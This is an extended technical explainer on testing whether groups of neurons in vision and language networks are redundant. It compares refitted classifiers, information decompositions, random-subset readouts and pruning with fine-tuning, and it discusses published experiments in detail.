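In small sequence models (not vision networks), Jiang removed the direction in a layer's activations that a linear classifier had used, then refitted the classifier. In a task about how deeply brackets are nested, the refitted classifier did as well as before, but the model lost close to a third of its accuracy. In a task about whether a count is odd or even, the refitted classifier also recovered, and the model was hardly affected. The information was still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

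### How to run the comparison

Let T be the removed neurons and R the others in the same layer. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the intact network on a set of images and record the layer's activations. No weight in the network changes, then or later.
2. Choose a target C, such as "dog face present" or the breed.
3. Fit one classifier that predicts C from R, and another of the same type that predicts C from R and T together.
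4. Compare the two on new images.
5. Repeat with matched random groups in place of T.

The classifier without T doesn't receive T's activations, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a replacement value for them, such as zero or the mean. Later layers can't compensate for their removal because the classifier uses the tested layer directly.

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but the loss is closer to the definition of informational redundancy. Let L be a classifier's average loss on new images, −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If both classifiers gave the true probabilities, then

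L(R) − L(R and T) = I(C; T | R)

Real classifiers fall short of this ideal by different amounts, so the measured difference may be too large, too small or even negative.

With G for the concept group, S for some of its members and O for the neurons outside it, different pairs of classifiers answer different questions:

| Question | Inputs of one classifier | Inputs of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Can the surviving members replace S? | G without S | G |
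| Can neurons outside the group replace all of it? | O | O and G |
| Can the rest of the layer replace S? | everything except S | the whole layer |

The comparison in the top row tests redundancy within the group without zeroing most of the layer, which the old readout required.

### What the new classifier may miss

A classifier can fail to find information that is present in the activations. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a long-running disagreement over how powerful the classifier should be. Some researchers prefer simple classifiers, so that success reflects the activations rather than the classifier's own ability to compute. Others prefer the most powerful classifier available, because a weak one underestimates how much information is there.

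The right classifier depends on the claim. A linear classifier shows whether a weighted sum of the activations can separate the classes, which is roughly what the next layer could use. A claim that T adds no information at all needs stronger classifiers too. To study how well the input can be reconstructed from each layer, the paper starts with a linear decoder and then tries increasingly large ones. It also shuffles the targets to measure how much a decoder can fit when there is no real relationship to learn.

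The number of training images also affects the result. A linear classifier that distinguishes 100 dog breeds from 2,048 activations has about 205,000 weights. With 5,000 training images, it can easily fit accidental patterns, and 40 extra neurons add 4,000 weights that make this easier. Removing useful neurons may then appear to do no harm, or even to help. Limiting the size of the weights reduces this problem, provided the experimenter chooses the limit separately for each classifier. Repeating the test with more training images shows whether the gap between the two classifiers is stable.

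The result also depends on what the classifier has to predict. Deciding whether an image shows a dog requires at most one bit of information, but identifying one of 100 equally common breeds takes about 6.6 bits, so it makes sense to fit classifiers for both.

### A neuron that is useless alone and decisive with another

Two neurons can be informative together even if neither is informative alone. Suppose one neuron indicates whether a dog's head points left or right, and another does the same for its body. The dog is looking back if they point in opposite directions:

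| Head | Body | Looking back? |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | no |
| left | right | yes |
| right | left | yes |
| right | right | no |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, as with the two on/off neurons discussed earlier. If all four cases are equally common, knowing only one direction leaves the answer at 50:50, but knowing both determines it. Ranking neurons by how informative each is alone would put both at the bottom.

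A linear classifier can also give a misleading result on this example. Logistic regression, the usual choice, can do no better than assign a probability of one half to every picture, even with both neurons. Its loss therefore stays the same when either neuron is removed, which makes that neuron seem redundant. A small decision tree, which can split on the head and then on the body, scores 100% with both neurons and 50% with only one.

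### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate such cases. For two neurons A and B, they split the total information about C into four parts:

I(C; A, B) = shared + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Shared information is available from either neuron, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Exact copies have only shared information, and the head and body neurons have only synergistic information. Two other quantities combine these parts:

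I(C; A) = shared + unique to A

I(C; A | B) = unique to A + synergistic

Removing A and fitting a new classifier estimates the second quantity. If that quantity is zero, A has neither unique nor synergistic information. If it is above zero, the lost information could be unique, synergistic or both.

Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives co-information, which is shared minus synergistic information. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that researchers traditionally used this one number to measure both. Co-information is 1 bit for two copies of a yes-or-no answer and −1 bit for the head and body neurons. A value of zero may mean neither kind of information is present, or equal amounts of both.

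These equations don't determine all four parts, so one of them needs its own definition. Williams and Beer define shared information by finding, for each possible outcome, the smallest amount that either neuron provides about it, and then averaging over the outcomes:

shared = Σ p(c) · min[ I(C = c; A), I(C = c; B) ]

One of their examples has three equally likely outcomes, such as terrier, spaniel and poodle. Neuron A is active only on terriers and neuron B only on spaniels. Together they identify the breed, which takes 1.58 bits of information. The neurons share 0.58 bits, because each always rules out at least one breed. Each neuron also has a third of a bit of unique information. The remaining third of a bit is synergistic, since recognising a poodle requires knowing that both neurons are inactive. Even detectors of different breeds are therefore partly redundant by this definition.

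The definition can even count unrelated information as shared. Suppose the target combines two independent facts, whether the dog is a terrier or a spaniel and whether it faces left or right, and each neuron supplies one of them. Each neuron provides one bit about every outcome, so the formula reports one shared bit, although the neurons have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the formula is not a fully satisfactory measure of redundancy and proposes a geometric measure instead. It also notes that there was no agreement on how best to measure redundancy and synergy.

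The number of parts grows quickly with the number of neurons, because the same information may be available, for example, either from one neuron or from two others combined. Two neurons give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. According to *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), finding a decomposition without negative parts is surprisingly difficult even for three neurons.

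The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Twenty neurons that are either on or off have over a million possible patterns, and 50,000 images can't cover most of them. If nearly every image had its own pattern, the pattern would seem to identify the class perfectly, even if the neurons were responding at random. A refitted classifier needs less data because it relies on assumptions about how the activations relate to the target, but it doesn't separate the information into parts.

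### Random subsets that do almost as well as the whole layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained new linear classifiers on random subsets of neurons from the penultimate layer of ImageNet-trained networks, without changing the networks themselves. They did this for four other image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers (102 kinds) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs). With a random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with the whole layer.

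They call this diffused redundancy, because many different subsets work about equally well. Their measure is

DR = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size that, on average, reaches a chosen share δ of the whole layer's accuracy. If 205 of 2,048 neurons are enough to reach 90% of that accuracy, DR is 0.9 for δ = 0.9. There are far too many subsets to test, so Nanda and colleagues tried a limited number of sizes and drew five random subsets of each.

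The table shows DR for δ = 0.9. The last column follows from DR and the size of the layer.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets | Neurons needed for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 115 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 102 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 205 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 102 |
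| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 205 |

ResNet-50 could lose 90% of the layer's neurons for CIFAR-10 or Pets, but only 20% for Flowers. The 20% is probably a lower limit, because the sizes listed in the paper's appendix jump from 50% of the layer to 80%, and the share needed for Flowers may be anywhere between the two.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. That can't be the only reason, since CIFAR-100 has almost as many classes as Flowers but a higher DR in this network. ImageNet has about a hundred dog breeds but very few flowers, so the layer may contain more neurons useful for telling pets apart.

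Width has a large effect on DR. CIFAR-10 needs between 100 and 205 neurons in every row, so the wider layers have a higher DR mainly because they have more neurons in total. Nanda and colleagues also compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with narrower penultimate layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer shrank, and the version with eight neurons needed over 90% of them. Doimo and colleagues found that random subsets of a wide last layer can also work with the original readout. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that above a critical size, these subsets perform much like complete networks of the same width.

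Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, increased redundancy, as did pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet. Dropout at rates from 10% to 80% made almost no difference, and it also hardly changed the SemanticLens redundancy score of ResNets.

Random subsets may work because each captures most of the variation in the layer's activations. Random subsets with more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for the most variation. But random mixtures of all the neurons did considerably worse than the same number of individual neurons.

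Removing neurons reduced accuracy more for some classes than for others. Nanda and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes, and found that it rose as they removed neurons. In the appendix's CIFAR-10 results, with a fifth of the neurons left, accuracy fell from 94% to 91% on cars but from 80% to 69% on cats. The average over the ten classes fell from about 89% to 83%, slightly more than the 5% in the paper's summary, which seems to be approximate.

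### Is a concept group more redundant than a random set?

Suppose a "dog face" group contains 40 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. A new classifier does almost as well on CIFAR-10 without 1,600 random neurons, so losing any 40 would hardly affect it. If removing the "dog face" group has no effect, the group is unusually redundant only if removing matched random groups does more damage.

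The comparison is more sensitive when the classifier uses few neurons. An experimenter could fit classifiers for the breed to one, two, five and ten members of the group, and to equal numbers of matched random neurons. Accuracy should level off after the first member if the members are copies, and keep rising if they carry different information. Leveling off is convincing evidence of copies only if larger sets of other neurons reach higher accuracy, because otherwise the task may have been too easy or the classifier too weak.

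Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, show how the choice of neurons matters less as more of them remain. Their networks had a single layer of 30 hidden neurons. They recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative, so that every input produced a pattern of 30 signs, and looked for the subset of neurons that best preserved the distribution of these patterns. This method needs no class labels. It minimises the mapping entropy

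S = Σ p(φ) · log[ p(φ) / p̄(φ) ]

where p(φ) is the share of inputs with pattern φ. Dropping neurons merges some patterns, and p̄(φ) divides the combined share of the merged patterns equally among them. If patterns with shares of 0.3 and 0.1 merge, for instance, each gets 0.2. Merging two equally common patterns costs nothing, even if they belong to different classes, so low mapping entropy doesn't guarantee that the subset retains the information a task needs.

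Mele and colleagues compared the chosen subsets with random ones in an artificial two-class task. The chosen subsets were clearly better with 8 or 12 neurons. Their advantage shrank at 15 and 18, and at 22 the two kinds of subset performed almost the same. In a second task, distinguishing shifted images of the digits 1 and 7, the chosen subsets did much better than most random ones between about 3 and 12 neurons, and the difference then faded.

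In the artificial task, the researchers refitted only the output's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, in effect setting a new threshold. Half of the hidden neurons responded to small regions of the input and half to wave-like patterns. Refitting the bias showed that either half alone could separate the classes. Because the halves shifted the output by different amounts, accuracy after removing either half would have been close to 50% with the old threshold, and each half would have seemed indispensable.

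The same paper shows that slight differences between neurons can stop the method from treating them as copies. In a network of 25 neurons, built as five sets of exact copies, the method selected one neuron from each set. After training produced near-copies, whose incoming weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the originals, the smallest selection that represented all five sets equally had 15 neurons. Small differences in the sign patterns affect the selection, whether or not they matter for the task.

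Evidence from language models is similar. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) selects neurons that help to detect a model's false statements and compares each selection with 250 random sets that have the same number of neurons in every layer. It trained a new linear classifier for each set, and the selected neurons had the clearest advantage when the sets were very small. On the TriviaQA questions, they beat the random average at every size from 4 to 256 neurons, but in another comparison, neurons selected from Qwen had no advantage at any size. For text embeddings, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping random entries worked about as well as keeping the first ones.

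Random removal is not always harmless. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) removed directions from the embeddings of models such as CLIP, then classified ImageNet pictures by comparing the embeddings with text. Removing random directions generally lowered accuracy, strongly for one version of CLIP, while removing the same number of directions identified as noise had no effect. This experiment removed directions instead of neurons and didn't fit a new classifier, so it doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues. But it shows that a chosen set can be much more dispensable than a random one, which is what anyone claiming that concept groups are redundant would have to show for those groups.

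### Keeping one neuron from each cluster

The most direct test of whether similar neurons can replace each other comes from language models. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, grouped the neurons of BERT and XLNet, two models that turn text into lists of numbers, by how strongly their activations were correlated over about 44,000 words. (Their "neurons" are the entries in these lists, 768 per layer and 9,984 in total, rather than hidden units.) The distance between two neurons was

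1 − |correlation|

so neurons that always moved in opposite directions also counted as similar. From each cluster, Dalvi and colleagues kept one random neuron and discarded the rest. They then trained new classifiers for 11 language tasks and compared their average accuracy with that of classifiers trained on all the neurons. In BERT, they could discard 85% of the neurons without losing accuracy, and in XLNet 92%.

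The clusters were much looser than they appear from these figures. The results use a distance setting of 0.7, which allows correlations as low as 0.3 within a cluster. At that correlation, a linear function of one neuron accounts for only 0.3² = 9% of another's variance, so many of the discarded neurons were not copies of the ones that stayed. They may have carried information that was unnecessary for these tasks, which Dalvi and colleagues deliberately count as redundant.

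The remaining 15% of BERT's neurons also come to about 1,500, spread over all layers. Given what Nanda and colleagues later found in vision networks, 1,500 random neurons might have worked equally well. Comparing the two sets would show whether the clustering helped. One could test vision networks the same way, by keeping one neuron from each concept group, training a new classifier on those neurons, and comparing it with classifiers trained on random sets of the same size.

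### The same kind of pruning with an old and a new classifier

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) pruned a vision network and tested it with both kinds of classifier. The network, a modified ResNet-18, converts aerial photographs into embeddings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts which of 27 crops or other types of land cover a photograph shows.

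Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, labels each neuron by captioning the images that activate it most, summarising the captions with a language model, and checking the candidate labels on generated pictures. They grouped neurons with similar labels, then removed the neurons that had not joined any group. In one experiment they trained a new random forest after pruning, and in another they kept the forest trained on the unpruned network. Accuracy was 71.6% without pruning and 36.0% with all neurons removed.

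| Layer | Share removed | New classifier: ungrouped neurons removed | New classifier: random neurons removed | Old classifier: ungrouped neurons removed | Old classifier: random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.1% | 69.3% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| 4 | 59% (new), 51% (old) | 72.0% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
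| 5 | 56% (new), 57% (old) | 71.8% | 71.0% | 60.5% | 56.0% |

When half of layer 2 was removed, the old classifier lost 22 percentage points and the new one lost almost nothing. The removed neurons were far from redundant for the old classifier, but the final embeddings still contained nearly all the information the task required. This information had also survived the later layers, whose weights had not been adjusted to the pruning. With random removal, the new classifier lost at most 2.7 points, which again shows that a refitted classifier depends little on which neurons are removed.

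The experiment removed the neurons whose concept no other neuron shared, so it doesn't test redundancy within concept groups. If sharing a concept made neurons replaceable, these should have been the hardest to replace. Removing them did less damage than removing random neurons, some of which must have come from groups. But Bai and colleagues also found that small clusters tended to have vague or irrelevant labels, so many of the ungrouped neurons may have contributed little to begin with. A test of redundancy within groups would remove all but one neuron from each.

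Bai and colleagues removed neurons with a shared concept from another network, a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. Neurons labelled with "fishing" made up 42% of its layer 4. Removing them left the accuracy of every class unchanged, which suggests that they were inactive on these images, since a few predictions would probably have changed even if other neurons had substituted well for them. Removing the neurons labelled "pink" or "purple", 30% of the layer, lowered average accuracy from 95% to 24%, and six classes fell to zero. They did not compare this removal with a random one, and the loss may partly be so large because the readout no longer suits its input. Fitting a new readout to the other 70% of the layer would show how much information about forests or pastures was lost.

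## What does retraining the pruned network show?

A new readout can use only the information that the surviving neurons already carry. Engineers who compress networks usually go further and fine-tune the pruned network, training it a little longer and letting all its weights change. Accuracy often returns to nearly its old level, but the network may have learned the concept again, because fine-tuning uses the same kind of images and labels from which it first learned the concept. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the network never needed the removed neurons.

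Functional redundancy requires accuracy to stay within the tolerance ε while the weights stay fixed. If θ are the original weights, θ′ the weights after fine-tuning, and A(θ, T) the accuracy with weights θ and without the neurons in T, a successful recovery means only that

A(θ, ∅) − A(θ′, T) ≤ ε

A network can recover with fine-tuning even if pruning made its accuracy collapse, so recovery doesn't imply that the original network could do without the pruned neurons. It doesn't imply informational redundancy either. The condition I(C; T | R) = 0 concerns the activations R of the surviving neurons in the original network. Fine-tuning changes these activations, so afterwards they may contain information about C that only T carried before.

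### How does accuracy come back?

Sometimes fine-tuning only has to adjust the outgoing weights of the remaining neurons. For the two copies with outgoing weights of 5 and −4, pruning the second can be offset by lowering the first's weight from 5 to 1. The remaining copy still detects exactly what it did before.

In other cases a surviving neuron takes on a new concept. Suppose that a neuron's activation is h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Whenever h is above zero, an ordinary training step changes each incoming weight by

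Δwᵢ = −η · g · xᵢ

where η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the loss rises with h. Imagine a neuron for carpets that is slightly active on most dog pictures. The layer before it has a snout detector with an activation of 2 on these pictures, but the weight between the two is zero. If the pruned network now misclassifies the dogs and g is −0.5, each dog picture raises the weight by 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.01. After a hundred such pictures the weight is about 1, and the carpet neuron responds to snouts.

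The network may also learn to rely on other evidence, such as coats and legs, without relearning to detect dog faces. If so, covering the faces in the test images would reveal it, because the fine-tuned network would lose less accuracy than the original.

An experimenter can retrain the network in two stages to distinguish later layers adapting to the pruning from surviving neurons changing what they detect. The first stage freezes all weights up to and including the pruned layer and trains only the later layers. If no connections bypass the pruned layer, any recovery must come from information that the surviving neurons already carried. The second stage unfreezes the earlier weights and continues training. A large further gain suggests that the surviving neurons have changed what they detect, although the longer training could account for some of it.

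### Which networks need the same training?

Accuracy after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without fine-tuning other networks in the same way. Take these invented accuracies on dog breeds:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 80% | 83% |
| Dog group pruned | 62% | 81% |
| Matched random groups pruned (average) | 76% | 82.5% |

After retraining, the pruned network scores one point higher than the original. The unpruned network gained three points from the same extra training, so pruning left the score two points lower than it would have been. Removing random neurons lowered the score by half a point, so 1.5 points of the loss are specific to the dog group. Retraining reversed most of the 18-point drop measured before it, but the final scores don't show whether it repaired the network's weights or taught it the concept again.

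All the networks have to be trained on the same images for the same number of updates at the same learning rate. The order of the images affects the result, so it is best to repeat each run with several orders.

It also helps to record accuracy before the first update and then after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. If most of the accuracy returns while the weights have hardly moved, the surviving neurons probably carried the information already. Relearning would produce a slow rise in accuracy, but so can simple repairs if the learning rate is low. In networks with batch normalisation, the stored statistics start to change with the first batch, so the baseline should be the accuracy measured after recomputing them but before updating any weights.

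A stricter test leaves all dog pictures out of the fine-tuning set. The network then has little opportunity to relearn dog faces, though it may learn to avoid predicting dog labels. The unpruned control shows how large this effect is. Training the network to reproduce the intact network's outputs instead of the labels, known as distillation, should reduce the effect.

### What fine-tuning does on its own

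Including an unpruned control can change the result considerably. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned individual weights in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and left every neuron in place. For each neuron, the main method, Wanda, removes the incoming weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then trained each pruned network for two more passes through ImageNet's training images, or about 80,000 updates, and gave an unpruned network the same training.

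| Weights removed | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| 30% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 81.6% |
| 70% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 61.5% |

The original network's accuracy was 83.7%. After half the weights were removed and the network was retrained, accuracy was 2.1 points lower, but the control, an unpruned network fine-tuned the same way, lost just as much, so pruning caused no additional loss. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, and fine-tuning accounts for 2.1 of them. Fine-tuning the unpruned network at a tenth of the learning rate lowered its accuracy only to 83.0%, which is why the control must be fine-tuned with exactly the same settings as the pruned network.

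Fine-tuning can change many individual predictions even when accuracy hardly changes. The control kept all its weights, but its predictions differed from the original network's on 10% of the images. The predictions of the network with 70% of its weights removed differed on 12.2%. Changed predictions in a fine-tuned network are therefore poor evidence that pruning removed something important.

Retraining restored much of the pruned networks' accuracy but not their tolerance to damage. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the activations throughout each network with their means, the original kept 76% of its accuracy and the control kept 74%. Networks pruned to 70% kept only 50% to 55%, depending on the method of pruning and recovery, and those pruned to 90% kept 1% to 2%. Pruning may have removed spare capacity that protected the original network, or it may have made the network more sensitive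 to disturbances in general.

To locate the damage without retraining, Zhang restored removed weights in class circuits. A class circuit is a set of neurons and other activations that is enough to reproduce the network's decisions about one class when everything outside it is held at its mean. Pruning to 70% without fine-tuning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the removed weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets reversed at most 42%.

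This approach would also suit concept groups. After pruning a whole dog-face group, an experimenter could return one member at a time with its original weights and measure how much accuracy each restores. Because the network isn't retrained, the gain comes from that member alone.

### Do compression methods test concept groups?

Some compression methods choose neurons by what they respond to, so their results may look like tests of redundancy within groups. One motive for such methods is that ranking neurons separately can preserve duplicates. If two copies each have an importance of 0.5 and a unique neuron has 0.4, a method that keeps the top two keeps both copies and discards the unique neuron. Danek and Ramaswamy, in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, credit Yao and colleagues (2021) with identifying this weakness. Yao's interpretability-based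 filter pruning looks for filters in the same layer that have the same meaning and removes the surplus ones. (A filter is the set of weights that produces one channel, so removing it removes one neuron.)

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, remove similar neurons more directly. They pair each neuron with the one in its layer whose feature map has the highest cosine similarity to its own. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they delete one of the two at random, fine-tune the network, and repeat. This comes close to testing whether similar neurons can replace each other, but the threshold is very low, at 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With 20 active neurons, a similarity just above 0.05 is enough, even though the two feature maps are then almost orthogonal.

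Their networks are also unusual in that each one draws a single picture, such as a skull or an apple, by computing a colour for every pixel position, so there is no classification accuracy to report. Instead, Do and colleagues change one weight at a time and ask a vision-language model about the picture. They report the share of weights whose change leaves the subject recognisable, which was 0.05 to 0.28 after similarity-based pruning and zero after pruning to the same size with three other methods. But it is unclear what this score measures, because in the main text "yes" means that the subject is still recognisable, while the printed prompt asks whether the picture has meaningfully changed.

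Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSemSlice*, compare a set of neurons with the entire layer. For each class, they add neurons in order of their contribution until the set represents the images in nearly the same way as the full layer. Let M be a table with an entry for each pair of images, the dot product of the layer's activations on the two, and let M′ be the same table for the chosen neurons. The similarity is

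(M · M′) / (‖M‖ ‖M′‖)

and the process stops when this value exceeds a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99. The network keeps every neuron chosen for at least one class.

This rule doesn't necessarily remove copies. In a layer of just two identical neurons, either one alone gives a similarity of 1. But in a larger layer, two copies that both contribute strongly enter the set early, and both stay. The rule can also discard unique neurons if their activations are small. If one neuron's activations over the images are at right angles to another's and half as large, dropping that neuron leaves a similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.97. That meets most of the thresholds, even though no other neuron carries the dropped neuron's signal.

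The experiment is still useful because it tests functional redundancy directly. Zhou, Li and colleagues zeroed the other neurons and measured accuracy without retraining. They could halve the parameters of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, one fully connected layer holds 88% of this network's parameters. Removing 57% of that layer's neurons would be enough to halve the total, so the result doesn't mean that half the neurons in every layer are redundant.

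Before developing this rule, they also found that the number of neurons a class needs varies widely. In a VGG-16, they ranked the neurons by their contribution to each class and zeroed those ranked between the top 10% and the top 20%. Accuracy was still 81.8% on one class but fell to zero on three others.

In *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026) chose which neurons to prune based on the concepts an engineer wants to keep. They pruned two layers of VGG-19, each with 4,096 neurons, for a task with ten broad classes such as "dog", "equine" and "ship". For each class, they fitted a decision tree that uses activation thresholds to separate pictures of the class from the rest. In one illustrative rule, a picture shows an equine if one neuron's activation is at most 1.65 and another's is at most 3.21. They deleted the neurons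 that appeared in no rule, fitted new trees to the smaller network, and repeated the process until they could remove no more neurons.

A decision tree tends to leave out copies, since after a split on one neuron, its copy adds no information. But it also leaves out neurons with different information if it can separate the classes without them. The pruned network still uses its old weights, which may have relied on both copies, so retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy. Formica and colleagues also point out that the deleted neurons may help recognize other classes. VGG-19 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their task uses only 20, two for each broad class.

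The share and the effect of the neurons removed differ considerably between these methods:

| Method | Removed | Fine-tuning | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | 94% of the weights in one example | after each round | network for drawing one picture; no classification accuracy | three other pruning methods |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | 50% of AlexNet's parameters | none in this test | accuracy 0.38% lower | other ways of selecting neurons, which lost around 70% |
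| Formica and colleagues | 82% and 84% of the neurons in two layers | none reported | accuracy fell from 84.8% to 75.2% | other versions of the same method |

None of these comparisons uses random neurons, so they can't show how much the concept or similarity rule contributes. As the experiments with new readouts showed, random subsets of a wide layer can do surprisingly well.

Formica and colleagues' results do show that the choice of neurons matters. When they also fitted the trees to pictures that the network had misclassified, 1,038 and 766 neurons remained in the two layers after one round, and accuracy was 70.8%. The standard version had only 804 and 747 neurons left after 50 rounds, but its accuracy was 75.5%. It kept a better set, but a random set of the same size could have done better or worse than either of these sets.

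### Can a network relearn a concept that pruning removed?

Danek and Ramaswamy tried to remove the concept of watermarks while pruning VGG-16. ImageNet's photographs of cartons and crates often have watermarks, which a network can use as a shortcut to recognize those classes. They divided one layer's activations into four sets of 128 directions, found the set that responded to watermarks, and removed it from the layer's output.

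They then estimated how much each filter contributed to the class score. Filters that mainly contributed to the watermark directions now had low estimates, so they were among the first removed. After removing each 5% of the filters, the researchers trained the network for two epochs on 650 pictures per class. Reaching their target of removing 80% took 16 steps, or 32 epochs, plus a final round of fine-tuning.

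During fine-tuning, they temporarily put the watermark directions back. The network could then use watermarks again and represent them in other directions that the next step would not remove.

The first task was to distinguish cartons from dugongs, which are sea mammals. The critical test images showed dugongs with watermarks, which a network that relies on the shortcut tends to misclassify as cartons. Over five runs, Danek and Ramaswamy's method gave higher accuracy than ordinary pruning by contribution scores, both on these images and overall.

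It didn't significantly help with the second task, distinguishing crates from packets. Even before pruning, the network classified only about 60% of the watermarked packets correctly. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that when a network depends strongly on a concept, it may encode the concept in other directions during fine-tuning.

The training rule above makes this plausible. Weights change quickly when g is large, which happens when the network makes many mistakes that the concept could correct. Watermarks would correct few mistakes between cartons and dugongs, which look very different, but more between crates and packets, which are easy to confuse. By the same reasoning, a network that must distinguish a hundred dog breeds should relearn dog faces quickly after pruning, so recovery would be least informative for the concepts that matter most.

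But Danek and Ramaswamy didn't test whether the network had encoded watermarks again. The chosen directions may have missed some watermark information from the start, or packets may have been hard to recognise for other reasons. Fitting a classifier to detect watermarks could help distinguish these possibilities. If it succeeds after the directions are removed but before any fine-tuning, the removal was incomplete. If it succeeds only after fine-tuning, the network has relearned the concept. Recomputing the four sets of directions after each round would also help. Danek and Ramaswamy recommend this, but it required too many resources for their experiments.

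When they pruned without fine-tuning between steps, performance collapsed, but two, five and ten epochs of fine-tuning per step all gave similar results. The final network's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the deleted filters were functionally redundant in the original network.

A network can also recover without relearning the removed concept. In a third example, they removed the directions for the ball from a network that recognises basketball pictures, and pruned 80% of its filters. Heatmaps of the pruned network showed less reliance on the ball and more on players, jerseys and the court. The network seems to have switched to other evidence, so its success wouldn't show that another neuron had been a spare ball detector.

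### Do the surviving neurons keep their concepts?

If fine-tuning changes what neurons detect, the concept groups found before pruning may no longer describe the network. Zhang measured how well neurons in the last block of DeiT-III separate images of a class from other images. For each class, Zhang averaged this measure over the 50 neurons estimated to influence the class score most. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

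| Network | Average separation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 0.773 |
| 70% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 0.791 |

Neurons in the pruned and fine-tuned network were less specific than in the original, but fine-tuning without pruning lowered specificity slightly more. In DeiT-B, a related transformer, fine-tuning alone also made neurons less specific, and adding pruning lowered their specificity further. The effect of pruning on neurons' concepts may therefore differ between networks, and it is easy to confuse with the effect of fine-tuning.

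These averages don't track individual neurons, and neither do general statements about how interpretable neurons are. According to Zhang, earlier work, including *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), found that individual units in pruned image classifiers were no easier to interpret than before. But a neuron could switch from detecting wheels to detecting dog faces and still be just as easy to label.

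In the small drawing networks, the feature maps that remained after similarity-based pruning and fine-tuning had clearer shapes and were often symmetrical. They were also less similar to one another than those in networks without this pruning, though deleting similar neurons would have this effect even without retraining.

Each neuron that survives pruning keeps its place in the network, so in principle it is easy to track. An experimenter can label every neuron before pruning and again after fine-tuning, using the same images, and count those that have newly become dog-face detectors. The unpruned control provides a baseline. If three neurons become detectors there and nine do in the pruned network, pruning probably caused about six of the changes. The experimenter can then remove the nine, without further training, to test whether the network relies on them. If accuracy on dogs collapses,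 while removing matched random neurons has little effect, the network has recovered at least partly by building new detectors.

### What does a recovered network establish?

If a pruned network recovers its accuracy after retraining, this shows that a smaller network can perform the task about as well on the images tested, which is most of what an engineer who wants to save memory needs to know. If a network with 100 neurons in a layer performs as well as one with 500, the task requires at most 100 neurons in that layer, but the original network may still have used all 500, each for something different.

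An experimenter can test how much the original neurons contribute to the recovery by training a network of the same reduced size from random weights. If this network reaches the same accuracy, the recovery is little evidence of what the surviving neurons had learned before pruning. If it does worse after equally thorough training, the surviving neurons gave the pruned network a useful starting point.

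A failure to recover can be more informative than a recovery. Suppose that networks pruned of matched random groups regain their accuracy after retraining, but the network pruned of the dog group stays several points below them on dog breeds, even after much longer training. The dog group then contributed something that the remaining neurons could not easily learn to replace. This is strong evidence against redundancy if the result holds over several runs and learning rates.
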